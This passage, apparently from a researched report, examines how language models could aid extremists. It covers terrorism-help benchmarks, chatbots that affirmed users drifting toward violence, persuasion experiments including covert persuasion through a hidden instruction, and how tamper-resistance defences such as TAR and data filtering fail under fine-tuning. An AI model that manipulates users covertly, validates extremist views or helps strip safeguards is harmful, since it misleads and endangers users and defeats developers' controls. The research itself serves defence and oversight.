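Other researchers have studied whether models give terrorists practical help. In July 2026, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a benchmark at the United Nations. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), by its director, Adam Hadley, describes the pilot. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to single questions with no follow-up. About a third of the responses gave meaningful help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would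 return. The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm, and with 42% when the team changed that purpose to research.

Two of the 27 models were uncensored, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of prompts, these two could have raised the overall rate of meaningful help by up to five percentage points. They are also the models in the pilot most similar to the one Nazzaro recommended, though their results are not evidence about ideological training.

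The benchmark has since grown. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that an October run covered more than 130 systems, 60% of which failed. The July figure counts responses and the October figure counts systems, so comparing them doesn't show that models became more dangerous.

### Radicalisation in conversation

A chatbot could also influence someone who never asks it for propaganda. In the ISD study, the average risk score of the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Companion apps did worse than general-purpose chatbots because they were more likely to validate the user's feelings or claims uncritically. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that one of them, Nomi, gradually gave in during a conversation about the supposed harm feminism does to men, and after ten exchanges wrote that it would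 no longer defend feminism. High-risk responses most often agreed with conspiracy theories and less often called directly for violence. Anthropic's Claude consistently calmed the conversation down.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, built its Elevate benchmark to study chatbot conversations involving radicalization to violence. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain that earlier tests such as XGUARD measured the deliberate production of extremist content and rarely included long conversations. For Elevate, the team writes opening messages based on research into real extremism, then has a simulated user continue the conversation with each chatbot. A panel checks the scenarios for realism, and its members include people who help others leave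 violent movements.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), project leader Mackenzie Rice describes the finished test of 11 chatbots. In some scenarios the user seeks information, and the chatbot has to notice when to decline. In others the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme. At a minimum, the chatbot must not endorse the user's extremist ideas or introduce new ones. A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail it. Rice's team didn't require unanimity because people disagree about when venting becomes dangerous. This is a sensible way to handle borderline cases, but scores partly depend on when the judges considered venting dangerous.

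Some people have already moved towards violence while talking to ordinary commercial chatbots. A man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 had a long relationship with an AI girlfriend on the app Replika. Dukić and colleagues write that the chatbot did not explicitly advocate terrorism, but kept affirming him as he came to see the killing as a moral act. More recently, The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* described a lawsuit alleging that Gemini drew Jonathan Gavalas into a delusion and sent him to attack a truck at Miami airport. He later took his own life. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. Neither case shows that the chatbot alone caused the plan, and neither involved a model trained on an ideology.

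### What ideological fine-tuning adds

An extremist who wants articles and posts has little to gain from fine-tuning. Ordinary models write much of this material on request, and uncensored ones refuse almost nothing. They can also discard any article that strays from the ideology. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, whom Hadley cites, argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, and that terrorists favour cheap, simple tools. Hadley replies that an uncensored open-weight model fits that description very well. It does, but a model that a group has to train itself fits less well, because someone has to prepare the training text and check the result.

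Fine-tuning could appeal to an extremist group because having its own model would give it privacy, freedom from account bans, ideologically consistent answers, and a companion that never disagrees with its recruits.

The first two advantages are real, since nobody can read the conversations of someone who runs a model at home, or close their account. Windeler and Rice describe a case in which this might have mattered. The perpetrator of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police, but the company did not contact them. With a private model, there would have been no such team. However, anyone who downloads a ready-made open-weight model and runs it gets these advantages without further training. CopyCop probably became independent of American companies this way.

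Some experiments suggest that training gives a model more consistent views than prompting does, though they didn't test extremist ideologies. Right-leaning answers about economics affected GPT-4.1's answers on other topics more when it was trained on them than when they were in its prompt. Llama also defended false facts better when it had learned them through training than through a prompt. An extremist ideology might likewise hold up better if it is trained in, which would matter more for a public chatbot than for a stream of articles.

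Ordinary companion apps already almost never disagree with their users, as when Nomi gave in on feminism. But if a user began to doubt the ideology, such an app might well encourage the doubts, while a companion that recruits for a movement would try to dispel them. Fine-tuning could plausibly produce a companion that recruits. Arya may already be one, but if Gab made it with a hidden instruction, that would be evidence that prompting is enough. None of the tests above compared a trained extremist companion with a prompted one, or measured whether either changed a real person's views. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how such conversations relate to what people later do.

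## The 77,000-person persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much chatbots change people's views on mainstream politics. Its three experiments, then the largest of their kind, ran between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues in areas such as housing, immigration and taxation.

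Each participant first answered three questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their opinion in writing. The conversation could last from two to ten turns. Participants got the same pay if they stopped after the second turn, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. They then answered the same questions again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, which gives the measure

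persuasive effect = average agreement after a persuasive conversation − average agreement in the control group.

If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 points, which could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. The average effect across all the versions Hackenburg and colleagues tested was 9.4 points.

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them 41% or 52% more, depending on the model. A propagandist who only publishes articles therefore loses roughly a third of the effect a conversation would have.

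### Copying persuasive conversations and selecting replies

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make two open-weight Llama models more persuasive, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. They started with supervised fine-tuning, the method behind most of the ideological models described earlier. They trained the Llamas to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

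They also built a reward model, a model that scores another model's answers, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, along with a record of how far each person's opinion had moved. Given an unfinished conversation, it could predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the Llama model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the participant the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points. The small Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

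A little statistics shows what the gain depends on. Suppose the persuasiveness of the possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with the truth. The chosen reply then beats an average one by roughly

1.63 × ρ × s

with 12 candidates, and by 1.87 × ρ × s with 20. Extra candidates soon stop helping much, so a better result requires a more accurate reward model or more varied replies. Closed models gained only 0.63 points on average from the same method. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

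Imitation may have failed because of how the researchers chose the examples. Some conversations probably ranked among the most persuasive because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful from copying those. Supervised fine-tuning also used only successful conversations, while the reward model learned from both successful and unsuccessful ones.

The reward model did not change the Llama's parameters, so the persuasive system consisted of both the small open-weight Llama and the reward model, a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o that runs on OpenAI's servers and that OpenAI can switch off. Someone who wanted to be independent of American companies, as the operator of CopyCop did, would need an open-weight reward model. That may well be possible, but the experiments didn't include one.

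### The price of persuasion data

Changing a model's political stance is cheap because another language model can write the training examples. A thousand partisan answers cost about $3 to generate, and it is obvious which side they take. The reward model for persuasion had to be trained on data from real people, because you can't tell whether an argument will change a stranger's mind just by reading it.

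Such records are expensive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put the cost of one conversation at $2.39 on Prolific, the recruitment site that Hackenburg and colleagues used. This covers the participant's pay, the site's fee and running the model. At that price, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000. That is almost four years of John Mark Dougan's budget for CopyCop, around $3,000 a month, though a government or a national election campaign could easily pay it.

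Hackenburg and colleagues draw the more worrying conclusion that people with limited computing power could use these techniques to build highly persuasive systems and bypass developers' safeguards, for example to promote radical political or religious ideologies. They are right that little computing power is needed. Collecting the data is a real obstacle, but if a reward model leaked, others could use it without collecting the data themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) published only 24 example conversations, partly for privacy and partly because conversations labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasion model.

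A recent experiment suggests that fine-tuning on persuasive writing can sometimes make a model more persuasive after all. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Texts by an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model trained on conspiracy websites moved opinion by 0.10 on the study's agreement scale, compared with 0.06 for neutral texts. After the model was trained further on an existing collection of persuasive arguments, its texts moved opinion by 0.18, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. A final round of preference optimisation added almost nothing.

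This was cheap because others had already collected the arguments. But a model trained only on conspiracy websites may write poor arguments about the penny, so the extra training may just have repaired that damage. The Llamas in the larger study could already hold a normal conversation, so they had less to gain. Oddly, GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, although GPT models were clearly persuasive in the larger experiments. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and measured opinions only immediately after participants read the texts.

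Simulated readers might be even cheaper. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained by rewarding it for changing another language model's view. It became more persuasive to that model and to two others, but remained less persuasive than leading models. All the readers were language models, so the experiment can't show whether the training would also make the model more persuasive to people.

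A propagandist might not bother with this training. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructing models to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points, almost exactly what the reward model added to the Llamas. A newer version of GPT-4o beat an older one by 3.50 points because OpenAI had changed its training. Waiting a few months for a better open-weight model could therefore help more than spending $135,000 on conversations, although a propagandist with enough money would probably do both.

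### Facts in bulk

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions and found that telling the model to use facts made it most persuasive. Telling it to use stories helped less, and telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points.

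The researchers had a language model check 466,769 of the claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them accurate, but the more persuasive conditions were less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with the facts instruction and 78% with other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llamas' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points and made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

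The false claims were probably a by-product of pushing models to supply facts, since a model seems to run out of accurate ones and continue with false ones. This suits a propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy. But when the researchers told the larger Llama to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive, which means deliberate lying gives little advantage over an honest opponent who says as much.

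In 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers used leading closed models with the facts instruction and no persuasion training, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance.

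| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and length. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words. When it had to wait 92 seconds and write only about 55 words, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was exactly as persuasive as the debaters. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims.

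The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser who had worked for the charity's fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven closed models on 19,145 Americans, using the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants as issues. They counted how many people supported a policy, so their figures are not comparable with measures of average agreement. On college fees, the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a real campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7) and Grok 4 the smallest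 (11.8).

The same instruction to use facts made no overall difference in this study. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In the conversations, persuasion was strongly linked with urging people to take some action, but not clearly linked with citing sources and numbers. The amount of information may therefore matter less for newer models, or matter only for some. The models almost always complied, with a single refusal in the second of the two experiments, so a propagandist with a mainstream message does not need an uncensored model.

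### The effect after a month and after ten

A month after the nine-minute conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with people after a typical gap of ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The charity's gain had also disappeared when participants received another £1 after four and a half months.

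This decay would matter little to a campaign that reaches voters in the week before an election, but a movement that wants lasting converts would need to keep talking to them. Neither study tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Partisan chatbots and conspiracy theories

The models in these experiments argued for whatever side the researchers assigned. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to a chatbot with a fixed ideology. In that study, 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 and were not told that it might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services and discussed their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved 5.7% of the budget away from education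 and added 5.5% to veterans' services. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6% and added 5.0% to education.

In the other task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as the Lacey Act of 1900, and their opinions also tended to move towards the chatbot's side. The opinions of people who noticed the bias moved about as much as those of people who didn't. Most participants probably had weak opinions on these subjects beforehand, so the results are little evidence of how people would respond on issues where they already have firm opinions.

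Fisher and colleagues used instructions to make their chatbots partisan because fine-tuning would have required a lot of training data. None of the experiments measured whether a model trained on an ideology persuades people better than the same model told to argue for that ideology. A reader sees only the text, so the trained model would be more persuasive only if it wrote better arguments or stuck to its position better in a long conversation.

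One experiment did compare an altered model with the original. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When arguing for the theory, a version whose safeguards had been almost entirely removed by further training raised belief by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Standard GPT-4o raised it by 11.9 points, and the difference could be chance. The safeguards made so little difference because the standard model complied 97% of the time anyway.

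Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to defend, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect to 4.6 points. This could help companies that run their own chatbots, but whoever operates an open-weight model can delete the instruction.

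Two other results count against the worst fears. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the final experiment, conversations that promoted a theory had little effect on people's willingness to post in its favour, while conversations that debunked one greatly reduced the number willing to do so. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible.

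### Getting people to talk

All of these studies guaranteed a conversation about the chosen subject, but outside a study the subject has to come up first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, one group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

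Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point change could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive three-question index, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect, and the open conversation's effect was 0.36.

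Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page during the last three weeks. To estimate the effect on people who did encounter the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in exposure:

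0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks in a conversation about something else evidently don't persuade people much. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, so a company that pushed harder would probably lose customers.

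The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A model trained for persuasion might do better, but it would still have few opportunities to persuade. According to Anthropic figures the researchers cite, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

Getting people to talk politics with a chatbot is also difficult. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a political chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 votes.

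The researchers estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising, but their assumptions heavily favour chatbots. They assumed that a chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in the real world while an advertisement keeps 1%, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave. With the experts' median of 14%, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but they would have to be many times more persuasive to close that gap.

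The study of expert persuaders accepts much of this argument. It notes that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person, so reach can matter more than skill in mass persuasion. Text is the cheapest part of an AI propaganda campaign, but producing more of it doesn't bring more readers. CopyCop depended on influencers to spread its stories.

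### From policy issues to extremism

The experiments are poor evidence about recruitment to violent movements. The researchers paid the participants, who were willing to spend time in conversation with a stranger, and most of the statements had many respectable supporters. A person who moves from 45 to 55 in support for nationalising the railways gives up little, but someone who starts at zero on whether a race war would be desirable would have to overcome moral revulsion, the disapproval of friends and the fear of prison.

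The conspiracy experiments come closest, because most of the theories were false and some were malicious. But participants chose theories they already thought might be true, and their average belief started at about 55 out of 100, so the results don't show that a chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic. The experiments also found no clear effect on public posting, which suggests that people can privately change their beliefs a lot without acting on the change.

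Two recent studies measured attitudes to violence, but neither tested whether people can be persuaded to favour it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment after the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk that measured support for political violence, but its aim was to reduce conspiracy beliefs. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports that persuasion slightly increased AI agents' support for violent protest and made them more willing to go to war. Unlike people, these agents have no friends who might disapprove of their views. A direct test on people would mean trying to make some of them favour violence, which an ethics board seems very unlikely to allow.

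Reach is also a different problem for an extremist chatbot. People who open Gab's Arya may want to talk about politics, so it has far more chances to persuade them than a general assistant that has to bring up basic income in a chat about holiday plans. But many of its users presumably agree with it already, so their views can't shift much further. It could most influence people who arrive curious or aggrieved and keep coming back, with nobody to correct what it tells them. A paid survey with a ten-minute conversation and a full debriefing can't show what would happen to them.

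## Tamper-resistant training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the filters and monitoring that come with it, so lasting protection has to be in the parameters. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model's safeguards in place when someone later fine-tunes it. Researchers have developed the technique mostly to keep models from helping with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Whether it could also stop ideological fine-tuning depends on how similar the two problems are.

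### How TAR rehearses an attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR is meant to change how a model would answer after someone had tried to retrain it, whereas ordinary safety training changes how it answers now.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first suppressed its knowledge of a hazardous subject, by pushing its internal activity on texts about that subject towards random noise. This was easy to undo. Accuracy on biosecurity questions fell to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage makes the suppression harder to reverse by running one training loop inside another:

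1. The inner loop takes the current model and fine-tunes it on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. A step is one update of the parameters.
2. At several points along the way, the software measures how far the attack has succeeded.
3. The outer loop goes back to the parameters from before the attack and changes them so that the attack would have achieved less, while keeping the model's performance on ordinary text.
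4. The process starts again from the changed parameters, 750 times in all.

Formally, TAR looks for the parameters θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ L_attack(A(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

A(θ) stands for the parameters after a simulated attack A, and E is the average over different attacks. L_attack is high when an attack has succeeded. L_retain is high when the model predicts ordinary text badly or its internal activity on such text has drifted from the original. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight each goal gets. The objective is to find a model that is still useful now but would be useless for the hazardous task after an attack.

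Calculating exactly how each original parameter affects the outcome of 64 further steps would take too much memory, so the researchers used a shortcut. They worked out what change would have made the attacked model worse at the hazardous task and applied that change to the original model.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_attack. When the researchers used a loss that made the correct next word of a hazardous text as improbable as possible, the model learned to do very badly in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by maximising entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in the 64 steps.

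### Results and costs

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous expertise without containing it. They attacked each protected model in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25. The last two columns show general knowledge outside the protected subject, before any attack.

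| Subject | No defence | TAR, after attacks | Best earlier method, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR protected the model much better than earlier methods, but general knowledge fell by 10.6 points on average. Giving less weight to the attack term reduced this loss. In the biosecurity version, cutting that weight to a quarter left general knowledge at 62.5%, but accuracy after attacks rose to 39.9%. The training ran on eight A100s, which any serious developer can afford for an 8-billion-parameter model, though the researchers acknowledge that larger models would be computationally challenging.

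TAR can also harm honest users. When it withstood an attack, the attacked model usually lost its general knowledge too. That doesn't matter if the user is an attacker, but a biologist whose training data happened to include some of the guarded material could end up with a broken model.

### Later tests of durability

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found both much more fragile than reported. Small changes to the tests could make the protection fail, even against the kinds of attack the defences were supposed to withstand. They recommend that developers state precisely what a safeguard resists, as makers of safes do. One standard rating for safes means only that the door will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools.

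Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in response. They found a bug that had made their test attacks more like the simulated ones than intended. After fixing it, they reported consistent protection for 500 steps and variable protection at 1,000. This is much weaker than the original claim, which Qi and colleagues put at up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

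*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model, defended or not, scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The TAR model's worst compliance score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's, but even before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

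The researchers themselves also built seven defences into three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a weakened attack. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might keep an ordinary company from accidentally damaging a model's safeguards, but a determined attacker would train the model harder.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks used in training, while *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defences erode when training continues. The most useful overall estimate comes from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a March 2026 survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues. It found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but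 that the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR is meant to block access to knowledge already in the model. A developer can instead remove the relevant text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

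For "Deep Ignorance", researchers filtered training data to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. In the strict version, they deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training set. In another version, a small classifier also reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase of training, and about half of those were kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

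The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the missing knowledge either. It did quickly disable circuit breaking, the main alternative tested, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

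However, filtering failed when the prompt included a passage with the missing facts, which a filtered model could use about as readily as an ordinary one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could often just read it, so the model may add little.

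Ten thousand steps also takes little compute in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 cards, or roughly $100 at recent rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is getting good text to train on. The dataset they used in their attacks and the accompanying test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data is a meaningful bottleneck.

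Filtering does not always work. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology performance. The datasets may be so large that half the text is still enough to learn from.

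*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. It leaves open whether this trend continues beyond 7 billion parameters, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by actively suppressing a subject during pretraining. They alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. This is a big improvement, though on a very small model. *Removing Information Content Does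 Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cautions that the absence of information doesn't guarantee tamper resistance.

### An ideology is not a body of secret facts

Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences against ideological fine-tuning. Paschalides and colleagues call for robust safeguards against it but do not test any, and the safety tests in *TamperBench* measure compliance with harmful requests, not political slant. Any conclusion about whether the defences would prevent it therefore has to be inferred from how they work.

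The most relevant evidence concerns the difference between knowledge and propensities, O'Brien and colleagues' term for tendencies to act in a certain way. Other researchers had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts because those come from a small share of the training documents, but not for propensities, which do not require precise knowledge. One of their examples of a propensity is following a particular set of principles, which is close to having an ideology.

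This is a hypothesis, but it fits the political experiments, in which a few dozen partisan examples were probably enough because the model already knew the arguments. To prevent that by filtering, a developer would have to remove those arguments from the training data. A word list drawn from nationalist or Marxist manifestos would flag a large part of historical writing and political journalism. A model trained on what remained would be bad at summarising a bill and might not recognise Holocaust denial when a user repeated it.

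To show that honest users could still adapt a model protected by TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity version on economics. Its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score stayed near the level of guessing, which they rightly counted as a success. But in experiments by Graham and colleagues, training on economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right or left. Because TAR deliberately leaves economics open to further training here, there is no reason to expect it to prevent such a shift.

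The best argument for filtering training data here is that some political knowledge is limited in scope. GPT-3 needed only three examples to write like a QAnon believer because it had already learned the theory in detail, and a model that had never read about QAnon would have needed much more help. A developer could also leave out everything published by RT so that the model couldn't recite its articles. Filtering might make it noticeably harder to imitate a small movement with its own doctrines and vocabulary.

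But the missing text would be far easier to replace than a weapons dataset. Extremists publish their manifestos because they want people to read them, and another language model can write ordinary partisan answers. The attack on the filtered biology models made two passes through about 150 million tokens of text. Generating that much propaganda at $10 per million tokens would cost about $1,500. Having to spend that much would deter many hobbyists, but filtering probably can't force them to do so for a mainstream ideology, because the model has to know its arguments anyway.

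### Protecting the default in both directions

A developer who gave up on removing knowledge could in principle use TAR's objective to keep the model's political position from shifting. The inner loop would simulate partisan fine-tuning, and L_attack would measure how far the model's answers moved from balanced ones. The simulation would have to include training in every political direction, because the same procedure can serve opposite ends, as it did for Wachter and colleagues.

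A defence could be built to resist fine-tuning in any ideological direction. The harder problem is that many people have good reasons to change a model's political slant. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects that China's government censors, which would have been impossible if DeepSeek had successfully protected R1's political answers. Tamper resistance preserves whatever slant the developer left in the model, including one required by a government. This problem hardly arises with biological weapons, because few people have a legitimate need to restore knowledge of them to a public model that lacks it.

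The defence would also hinder researchers who study propaganda, parties that want a chatbot to explain their own programme, and newspapers with an editorial line. If it had TAR's side effect, a political scientist who fine-tuned a protected model on parliamentary speeches might ruin the model for all other uses.

Training on innocuous answers about music or company finance can also shift a model's politics, so a defence against all political drift would have to simulate training on such subjects. TAR's effectiveness depends heavily on which attacks it simulates. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out one kind of attack, accuracy after that attack was 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when they included it. A developer can list the main ways of teaching a model virology, but could hardly list every subject that might carry a political signal.

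A defence that resisted only openly partisan training would still block the most likely deliberate misuse of an open-weight model. A propagandist has no need to disguise the training data, because nobody inspects it, and openly partisan answers have a stronger effect. Subtle data is a bigger problem for companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models and for honest users, whose ordinary training could trigger a defence that was too sensitive.

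Even a perfect defence against fine-tuning would leave other ways to change a model's politics. The operator could write an instruction, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* shifted models' political answers without fine-tuning by altering their internal activity while they ran. Blocking fine-tuning would mainly prevent people from distributing a model whose slant persists without an instruction, which is a real but fairly small part of the misuse problem.

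### Guarding only against incitement

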